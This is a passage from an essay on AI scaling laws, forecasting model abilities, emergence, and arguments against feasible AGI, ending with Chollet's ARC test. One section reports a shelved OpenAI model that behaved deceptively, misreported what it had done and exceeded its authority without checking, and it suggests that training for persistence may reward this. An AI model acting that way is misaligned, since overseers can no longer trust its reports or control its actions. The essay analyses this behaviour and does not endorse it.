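### A mistake in the fitted constants

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found an error in DeepMind's formula. They could not get the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of dots on a published graph. The formula fitted these points badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind's other two methods gave about 20 and Chinchilla was trained on 20.

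This had two causes. DeepMind had rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical dataset. The program that fitted the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up. One of the lead researchers confirmed this. The same fault made the published uncertainties so small that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

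Besiroglu and colleagues' own fit is

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

The new constants give Chinchilla a predicted loss of about 1.97 instead of 1.94, but they change the estimate of how much further scaling could reduce that loss. The old constants put Chinchilla about 0.25 above the loss of a perfect predictor, while the new ones put it only about 0.16 above, which leaves about a third less room for improvement. The formula works best for models like those used to fit it and is much less reliable for predicting where improvement will end.

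The corrected formula agrees with the other two methods on 20 tokens per parameter, so DeepMind's practical advice still held. It held because the team had estimated this ratio in three ways, which few of the studies that Henderson and Melis criticised had done.

### What OpenAI could forecast about GPT-4

Developers usually cannot afford to train a very large model twice. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company tried to predict the final loss of GPT-4's only full training run. OpenAI trained small models by the same methods, with up to 10,000 times less computation, and fitted a power law plus a constant to their losses on its own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction, made shortly after GPT-4's training began and without any results from that run, was very close to the final loss.

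OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming ability, measured by its success rate on HumanEval, a set of small problems that software can mark automatically. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as good. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

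This is the best early evidence that builders could predict what a large model would do. But it covers only problems that at least some small models could solve occasionally. The hardest problems were missing because forecasters cannot extrapolate from the success rate of a small model that fails every time. OpenAI also kept the model's size and training data secret, so outsiders could not check the fit.

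Extrapolation failed for some other abilities. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if the person lost. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on it, so the trend suggested that GPT-4 would do worse still, but it did much better. OpenAI also did not report a forecast for the simulated bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%.

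### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smoothly falling loss might hide sudden changes in what models could do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent cases. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

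On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did not make the same jump until 68 billion. So someone who had seen the jump in one family of models could not predict the size at which it would happen in another.

The Word in Context test also bears on the paradigm claim. In this test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about rivers and one about loans. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that its design was the cause, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance without that change. GPT-3's developers had blamed the design for a failure that came from the model's size, although before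 PaLM the evidence fit both explanations equally well.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model must get all 10 tokens of an answer right to score, and it gets each token right independently with the same probability, its chance of a correct answer is that probability raised to the tenth power.

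| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 10 right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 is a large improvement, but it hardly changes the score, so a researcher might conclude that the model has no ability at all. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 is a much smaller step, yet it lifts the score from 35% to 90%. A researcher who gave credit for each correct token would see steady progress throughout.

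Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, finding that on six emergent tasks the loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still flat. They thought all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred when the model only had to choose an answer from a list. But a multiple-choice score is also all-or-nothing, since a model gets no credit for almost choosing the right option. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, a 2024 paper, therefore reports results for MMLU and a similar Chinese test using continuous measures, including the probability the model gives the correct choice. Performance still stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value, and then began to rise.

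Chance also affects how a model performs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines models trained to add numbers in runs that differed only in their random seed. Their results on sums longer than those in training fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure. A builder who does a single training run could get a result in any of these clusters. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and researchers still can't tell which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes inside the network.

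A jump caused by the scoring may matter just as much to someone building a product. A bank transfer with nine of the ten digits in the account number correct still goes to the wrong account. Schaeffer and colleagues' reply is still useful, because the builder may be able to anticipate the jump by tracking a quantity underlying the score that changes smoothly. But the builder has to know which quantity to track and how good it must become before the system is useful. If no model has yet shown an ability, there may be no earlier case from which to learn this.

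### How often forecasts of ability fail

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked how often the loss predicts performance on downstream tasks, the ones people care about. They reexamined an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that, as the loss fell, performance followed a simple curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

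Small experimental choices could change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer options. The text used to measure the loss also mattered. One of two collections of training text seemed better for answering questions in conversation when researchers measured the loss on ordinary web pages, but the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

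Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, partly because they depend on the probability a model gives to wrong answers. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this problem. Suppose a better model raises the probability of the correct option from 0.25 to 0.35. It still gets the question wrong if it raises one of the wrong options to 0.40. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probability of each wrong option as well as that of the correct one.

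Lourie and colleagues did not claim that prediction is impossible. They had reused results from two existing projects, which might share the same biases, and they pointed out that training neural networks had also been unreliable before people learned how to do it. The models were far smaller than those companies sell. Small models often do little better than chance, so a study of them may exaggerate how irregular progress is.

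*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that a model's loss tracks its ability closely when the training text stays the same, even if researchers change the model's size, settings or architecture. So a developer who keeps the same text may be able to predict much of what a larger version of last year's model will do. But companies keep changing their training text because better text makes better models, and each change weakens the comparison with earlier models.

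### Forecasting reinforcement learning

The Kaplan and Hoffmann scaling laws cover only pretraining, but by 2025 companies were also spending heavily on reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the field had no comparable way to predict the results of this training. Its experiments used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives as

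r = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here r is the score after an amount of computation C, and r₀ is the score at the start. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the computation needed to get halfway from r₀ to A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts at 0.20, has a ceiling of 0.60, and gets halfway after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It will score 0.40 after 10,000 hours and about 0.56 after 100,000, and it will not pass 0.60 with any amount of further training.

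The researchers fitted a curve to the early part of an 8-billion-parameter model's training run and extended it. The model's performance followed the curve closely up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The researchers could also distinguish changes that raise the performance ceiling from changes that only help a model approach it faster. A larger model matched the smaller one's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation and then surpassed them.

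The method needs enough early data, because very different curves can start out almost the same. For example, a second model might have a ceiling of 1.00 and take 20,000 hours to get halfway. After 500 hours, both this model and the one above would have risen from 0.20 to about 0.22, so a forecaster could not tell them apart. After 100,000 hours, the model above would score 0.56 and the second 0.87.

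The curve also describes only the score on a chosen kind of task. In this case the gains carried over to AIME, a mathematics competition that was not part of training, but builders can't use that result to predict how the same training will affect the model's honesty or whether it will stop when told.

### Train, test and repair

Companies in 2026 build their leading models in a cycle. They use scaling laws and small experiments to choose the model's size, data and settings, and then pretrain it. Next they train it with reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and long tasks that require other software. Staff then test what the model can do and how it misbehaves. If they find a fault, they may add training examples, change what the training rewards, or add a filter that blocks certain requests. Then they test the model again, since a repair can cause new faults.

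In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of its results in internal tests. The release had been planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the new model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and tended to exceed its authority without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope or on communicating with users about its work. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not identify them.

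The model had become better at persisting with hard tasks. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between making a model more persistent and making sure that it does not act without permission. Persistence and acting without permission may well be connected, because training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks can also reward it for getting around obstacles, including a requirement to ask first. If so, the training score could have looked excellent while the model was becoming more likely to act without permission.

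OpenAI has not published the tests or said what it expected from them, so some of its staff may have foreseen the problem. But the company would hardly have planned an October release if it had predicted this result. The case therefore supports the procedure claim for the properties that mattered most here, since the builders knew what behaviour they wanted, trained a model to have it, and found out afterwards that the model fell short.

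Aircraft engineers also test what they build, but they can predict the result closely. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they broke. Engineers had designed the wings to survive 150% of the greatest load expected in service, and the wings broke at 154%. No AI company can yet set a target for how often a model exceeds its instructions and then build a model that comes within a few percentage points of that target on the first attempt.

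### The case that a theory is forming

Some researchers expect this to change. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that the parts of such a theory are already appearing, and that it will be a mechanics of the learning process. It would describe how a network's weights and behaviour change during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how objects move under forces.

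Part of the evidence comes from simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. One type is the deep linear network, like the two-layer one in Rahimi's lecture, which only multiplies and adds. Take the simplest case, in which the network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and the correct overall multiplier is s. If both weights start at the same small value, their product u grows at the rate

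2u(s − u).

At first u is tiny, so it grows very slowly. It grows faster as it gets larger, then slows down as it approaches s. Learning therefore has a long flat stretch followed by a rapid rise, even though the rule for updating the weights stays the same.

The equation also gives the timing of the rise. If u starts at 0.001, a network learning a multiplier of 2 gets halfway at time 1.9, in arbitrary units, while one learning a multiplier of 1 takes until 3.45. When the first is halfway, the second has covered only about 4% of the distance. In 2013 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, under simplifying conditions, a larger linear network learns each pattern in its data this way, strongest first. So a sudden gain in ability can have a short mathematical explanation, and in this simple case researchers can calculate its timing in advance.

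Theorists also study what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide. Random differences between individual weights then average out, which simplifies the equations. In 2021 Greg Yang and colleagues used this work to determine how to adjust a network's settings as it gets wider, so that the best learning rate for a small model is also close to the best for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one with 6.7 billion, and did better than the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once. Builders had previously chosen such settings by trial and error, and the theory helped them choose good settings before training the large model.

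These results are a serious answer to the view that deep learning can never be more than alchemy. They are also what Kaplan and colleagues had hoped for when they asked for a deeper theory from which to derive their scaling laws. But linear networks are too simple to use language, and real networks are not infinitely wide, so theorists still have to show how much of this applies to the models that companies train.

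Even a complete mechanics of learning might not be enough to let builders produce a chosen ability. Biologists have a good theory of natural selection and can calculate how fast a useful gene will spread through a population, but they could not have used it to predict the giraffe, which also depended on the trees, predators and ancestors that happened to be there. What a network learns similarly depends on its training text and tasks. Even if a successful theory of deep learning gave a short account of how networks learn, what a particular network has learned could therefore remain a Type 2 problem in Marr's sense, one with no short account. To predict that GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its authority, a theorist would have needed to know which of its millions of training tasks had rewarded doing so.

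## Arguments that training on data cannot get there at a feasible cost, 2018–2026

A better theory of learning might help people build general intelligence, or it might show that they never will. Physicists don't need to test each new design for a perpetual motion machine, because the laws of thermodynamics rule them all out. Most sceptics since Dreyfus had pointed to tasks that programs could not yet do, and later programs often did them. In the 2020s several researchers offered arguments meant to hold however much the programs improved.

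### A brain that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to perpetual motion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. They argue from five premises that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general cognitive ability of a crow, let alone a person.

1. An AGI must have an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
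2. The only way to build one is to write software that emulates the human neurocognitive system, which is roughly the brain and nervous system.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.

If all five are true, AGI is impossible. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they think the mathematics needed to apply those laws to it is out of reach. Loosemore had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from his local-global gap, because he thought researchers could find the right mechanisms by experiment.

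William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, answered Landgrebe and Smith in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He pointed out that "nobody can model complex systems" could mean either that no known mathematics is good enough or that no such mathematics can exist. Their conclusion requires the second, and Rapaport thought their book supported only the first. Turing proved that no method can always identify programs that never stop by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that one could. Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They examine existing methods, find them all inadequate, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that the necessary advance will never come. Rapaport replied that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

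Rapaport's other objection is more damaging, because it would hold even if mathematics never improved. An AGI only has to get results similar to a brain's, whereas premises 2 and 3 assume that it has to reproduce the brain's workings. A pocket calculator multiplies correctly without a model of how a schoolchild does it. Landgrebe and Smith wanted self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, and Rapaport answered that human drivers aren't. He also noted that engineers build steam engines and computers, even though Landgrebe and Smith count both among the systems that mathematics cannot fully analyse.

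Language models weaken premise 3 further, because developers trained them without a predictive model of the brain, using a huge collection of human writing and a procedure for reducing error. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the trained network is itself a model of human behaviour, and a poor one. But then its quality has to be determined by testing, and a fault in today's networks does not establish a limit on every possible machine.

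Rapaport thought that language models did not really understand anything, and that AGI would also need other methods, such as symbolic reasoning. He wrote that the book's argument showed, at best, that statistical learning by neural networks would not be enough by itself. That is still a version of the paradigm claim, but the book's premises don't prove it. They concern what mathematics can describe, and a network can learn to do something that nobody can describe mathematically.

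### Learning from a world that keeps changing

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, focus more on the data that machines learn from, which they argue are non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, the average from following one case for a long time can differ from the average across many cases at once.

They borrow an example from Ole Peters, who works on this problem in economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. These average 1.05, so the mean across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one of each ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the stake, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but the typical player has about 50 cents, because a few very large winners raise the average.

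The standard theory of machine learning guarantees good performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never provides a stable distribution, because people and their surroundings keep changing and every conversation creates a new context. On their view, a trained system will therefore always meet situations that its data did not cover.

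Landgrebe and Smith are right that the guarantee fails, but a system without a guarantee may still do well. A doctor who trained before 2020 had never seen a case of COVID-19, yet much of what she knew about pneumonia still applied. Landgrebe and Smith accept that people can respond appropriately to such situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They also accept that the brain is physical, so at least one physical system has this ability, and they need a reason why no artificial one could. Their reason is that nobody can model how the brain does it. This faces Rapaport's objection again, and evolution produced the brain without a model of anything.

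Landgrebe and Smith do better against two arguments that AGI must be possible. The first uses the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. They correctly object that training may never find such a network, even if it exists, and that the theorem assumes a fixed function. The second argument is that a computer could simulate a brain because it could simulate any physical system. They reply that someone would first have to know the state of about 10²⁶ particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly interacts. Dreyfus had made a similar point in 1965. Both replies show that AGI could be possible in principle and still be far from being built, but they don't show that it can't be built.

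Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this was already false, because almost every long prompt is a new sequence, and models answer many of them well. Landgrebe and Smith may have meant unfamiliar kinds of sequence, which is a more serious claim. But a month later Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude, and no training text contained that proof. A defender could give Alpöge most of the credit, but the prediction now depends on how unfamiliar a problem has to be, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not set that threshold.

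### A theorem about learning human behaviour

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her collaborators offered the formal proof that Landgrebe and Smith lacked. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), they assume that human thought is a form of computation, so a machine could have it in principle. They claim that getting there by learning from data would take an infeasible amount of computation. If the proof worked, it would establish the paradigm claim for every method of machine learning, including those not yet invented.

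They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples that pair a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method at all. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, small enough for the available memory, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

- **s** is a situation, written as a string of n bits, and **A(s)** is what the program does in it.
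- **B** is the set of all possible behaviours, and **B_s** contains the ones a person might show in that situation. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show 5 of them, a random guess looks human 5% of the time. That is the fraction |B_s|/|B|.
- **ε(n)** is the margin by which the program has to beat guessing. It can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

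This is a very low standard. The program only has to be slightly more human-like than chance, and the learning method does not have to find it every time. Van Rooij and colleagues still conclude that the task is intractable.

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as n², and intractable if no method can. At a billion steps a second, a computer using a method that takes n² steps solves a problem of size 100 in a hundred-thousandth of a second. With a method that takes 2ⁿ steps, it would need about 40 trillion years. Small cases of an intractable problem can still be easy. Like most results of this type, the theorem also depends on the assumption that a large family of problems called NP-hard has no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

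The proof is a reduction, meaning it shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of bits, each labeled yes or no, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable.

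1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, there is almost certainly no such program.

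On 10,000 fresh examples, a program that guesses will get 50% right, give or take half a percentage point, so a score of 60% would rule out guessing. Each step is fast, so together they would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara showed that this is impossible, so the fast learning method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human in casual tests but behaves wrongly in exponentially many situations. They argue that learning one ability at a time would not help, because a fast way of making the parts and combining them would be a fast way of making the whole.

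### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto found the flaw in step 2. As he explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, such as a cipher, whereas Dr. Ingenia's examples come from people. A method that learns well from people may learn nothing from a cipher, in which case the test in step 3 gives the wrong answer and the proof no longer reaches a contradiction. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

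The proof doesn't depend on the data being about people. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet photographs and "prove" that no machine can learn to classify them, although AlexNet learned to do so in 2012. The same proof would apply to sorting pictures into dark and light. Finding the shortest route through a set of towns is also NP-hard in general, but it is easy if the towns all lie on the shore of a round lake, because the driver can go round it.

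One defence of the theorem, suggested by Van Rooij, is that its proof covers only data a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows endless behaviour no person would produce, such as strings of words that break every rule of grammar. He considers a better defence, which is that people with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures, so some human behaviour might be as hard to learn as a cipher. For example, no machine can learn to predict the messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key. But other people can't predict them either, so failing at this would not make a machine less capable than a person. Learning may also become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps that people write down.

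The low standard in the theorem also makes it hard to reconcile with what language models do. When Chinchilla predicts text, its uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among about seven tokens, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Writing is human behaviour, and the model predicts it far better than chance. Models also tend to predict the next word better when given more of the preceding text, so their success isn't confined to short, simple situations. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite set of successes can refute it. But then it also implies nothing definite about situations of the size that people deal with.

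Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved whether learning human behaviour is tractable, and that a sound proof would have to define "human-like" exactly and account for the assumptions built into particular learning methods. The theorem, as it stands, therefore does not support the paradigm claim. Van Rooij and her collaborators have a stronger case when they reject claims that AGI is inevitable, because nobody has proved that it is.

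### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun has a much shorter argument, aimed at models that write one token at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability e of being a mistake that takes the answer off course. If mistakes are independent and the model never recovers from one, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

LeCun put this formula on a slide for a lecture at Harvard in 2024. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, repeat the argument and conclude that such models are brittle over long interactions. The formula gives these chances of a correct answer:

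| Mistakes per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

At the highest error rate in the table, getting one flawless 10,000-token answer would take about 22,000 attempts on average. If this described real models, tasks would quickly become too expensive as they got longer.

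Even if its assumptions hold, the formula sets no fixed limit on how much a model can write correctly. Each time developers cut the error rate to a tenth, a model can write ten times as much with the same chance of success. To establish a permanent barrier, LeCun would need to show that the error rate cannot fall below some level, which the formula does not do.

The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic, because most tokens in a long answer are easy and mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose one token in 1,000 is wrong on average, but the wrong ones come in bursts of ten. Bursts then occur once every 10,000 tokens on average, so a 1,000-token answer has about a 90% chance of containing no errors, compared with 37% if errors were independent.

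The assumption that a model never recovers matters even more. Suppose a system goes wrong with probability 0.001 at each step, but after going wrong it has a probability of 0.01, at each later step, of noticing and repairing the fault. In the long run it will be on course for a fraction

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001)

of the time, or about 91%. This stays the same after ten thousand steps or ten million. A programmer whose code fails a test is in a similar position, because she can fix it and carry on. Models trained by reinforcement learning often do this too, going back in the middle of a calculation to correct an earlier line.

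Checking software would reject the 17-million-line formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis if any necessary step were wrong. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing an uncorrected mistake, the whole proof would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of being sound. The proof was possible because software could find bad steps, which could then be repaired. By 2026 models were also completing programming tasks that take skilled people many hours, usually by running their code and fixing what failed.

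A defender of LeCun could object that the checking software is not part of the language model, which is a reason to doubt that the model could have produced the proof alone. But the argument was meant to show that long tasks are out of reach, and people also use checking software for their longest proofs. The formula is still a good warning about work in which nobody can check or undo the intermediate steps. For example, a model that misreads a contract on the first page may write fifty consistent pages based on the mistake.

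### What No Free Lunch averages over

Goldfeder and colleagues also use the No Free Lunch theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. David Wolpert and William Macready published it for search methods in 1997, and it has a counterpart for learning.

For example, suppose a learner sees the first three symbols of a sequence of 0s and 1s and has to predict the fourth. There are 16 possible four-symbol sequences. Each three-symbol beginning, such as 1, 1, 1, continues with 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. A learner is therefore right on 8 of the 16 sequences whether it always repeats the third symbol, always predicts the opposite, or always predicts 0. If all 16 sequences are equally likely, seeing the first three symbols doesn't help the learner predict the fourth.

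Almost none of the problems in such an average are ones anyone would want to solve. An object described by 20 yes-or-no features can take about a million forms, and the number of ways to label them "yes" or "no" is 2 multiplied by itself about a million times. In nearly all of these labellings, knowing some of the labels does not help predict the rest. Rules such as "if it has feathers, it is a bird" are rare among the possible labellings but common in the world people live in. Legg and Hutter allowed for this by giving simple environments more weight in their measure of intelligence.

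Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem against definitions of AGI that require a machine to do anything a computer could do. They argue that if a machine spreads limited energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. This is a reasonable objection to that goal, but the theorem does not determine how well one method can do on the much smaller set of tasks that people care about. Guerzhoy similarly argues that no model is best on arbitrary problems, but that a good model exists for any particular function a computer can calculate. The difficulty is finding a learning method whose built-in assumptions suit the problem, as convolution suits images.

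### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can learn a remarkable range of things, but they do not think human intelligence is general. They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people cannot see how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers now play far better. Bats are also far better than people at navigating by echolocation.

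Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected when LeCun made this argument in 2025. Hassabis thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. He said the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. With enough time, memory and data, the brain could learn anything a computer can calculate. Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems.

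Both sides have a point, but neither has identified what distinguishes a mind from other machines. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because a 1980s home computer with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it intelligent. No finite system could meet the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues reject. If general intelligence means being able to learn as wide a range of tasks as a person can, people have it by definition, however specialised they may seem compared with all possible minds. No Free Lunch does not show whether a machine could match people across that range.

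The replacement goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose is more demanding. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They want researchers to measure how quickly a system learns something new. They say their definition is closest to one from 2019 by the AI researcher François Chollet, who measured intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. A system that reached their goal would easily satisfy a definition of AGI based on the range of tasks humans can do. They therefore presumably think that range is attainable, although they doubt that a single architecture trained to predict tokens will reach it.

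They argue that, in practice, specialised systems will beat general ones. Training one network on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same weights. Their example is AlphaFold, which became so good at predicting protein shapes because its builders designed and trained it for that one job. They doubt that a machine that also had to fold laundry would do as well, unless it developed specialised parts.

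This is plausible, but a general system doesn't have to be the best at everything. Human biologists are much worse than AlphaFold at predicting how proteins fold, so they use it. A language model that can run other software can do the same.

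## Tests of generality and what they say about the distance, 2019–2026

François Chollet, then at Google, proposed the definition of intelligence that Goldfeder and colleagues found closest to their own, and he designed a test to go with it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he agreed with Wang that a machine's skill at a task reveals little about how well it learns. He argued that developers can give a machine as much skill as they like at any one task by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice data. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

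### Chollet's formula

For each task, Chollet's measure is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over a chosen range of tasks, with more weight for the ones people value most.

- **Skill** is how well the system ends up doing the task.
- **Priors** are how much of the solution it had before it started learning.
- **Experience** is how much new and relevant information it received while learning.
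- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the solution it needs in the test goes beyond what it started with and the simplest solution that worked in training.

Generalisation difficulty, priors and experience are each expressed as a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If the first needs 0.4 of experience and the second needs 0.9, the first scores (1 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores (1 × 0.5)/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5.

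Chollet illustrated generalisation difficulty with points on a line, showing that the shortest rule that fits past examples may prepare a learner poorly for future ones. Suppose a learner sees that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "yes if the number is above zero". If the next case is −0.1 and the right answer is "yes", this rule fails, while a learner that stored both examples and copied the answer of the nearest one would succeed.

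Like Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, the formula depends on finding the shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Chollet offered his definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a conversation, accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to it. That seems right to me, since a judge who learns slowly but decides wisely is also intelligent.

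### One ARC task

Chollet's practical test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task has an average of about three pairs of coloured grids that demonstrate a rule. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right within three attempts.

In one of Chollet's examples, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a version cut down to a single row, where R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty cell:

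| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | R . . . B . . | . . . R B . . |
| Demonstration 2 | . B . . . . R | . B R . . . . |
| Test | R R . . . B . | ? |

The answer is ". . . R R B .". Neither demonstration had a red object two cells wide, so a program that had learned only to paint one red cell beside the blue one would fail. Most people solve it easily because they see the two red cells as one object that moves.

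Chollet tried to make the tasks depend only on knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist, agents have goals, and small quantities can be counted. He avoided language and made every task different. He kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers could not prepare for them.

He acknowledged ARC's weaknesses, most importantly that nobody had checked whether success at it predicts success at anything else. He suggested that a machine as good as people at ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. But he called this highly speculative and compared it to Newell's hope that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities.

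### From 3% to 95%

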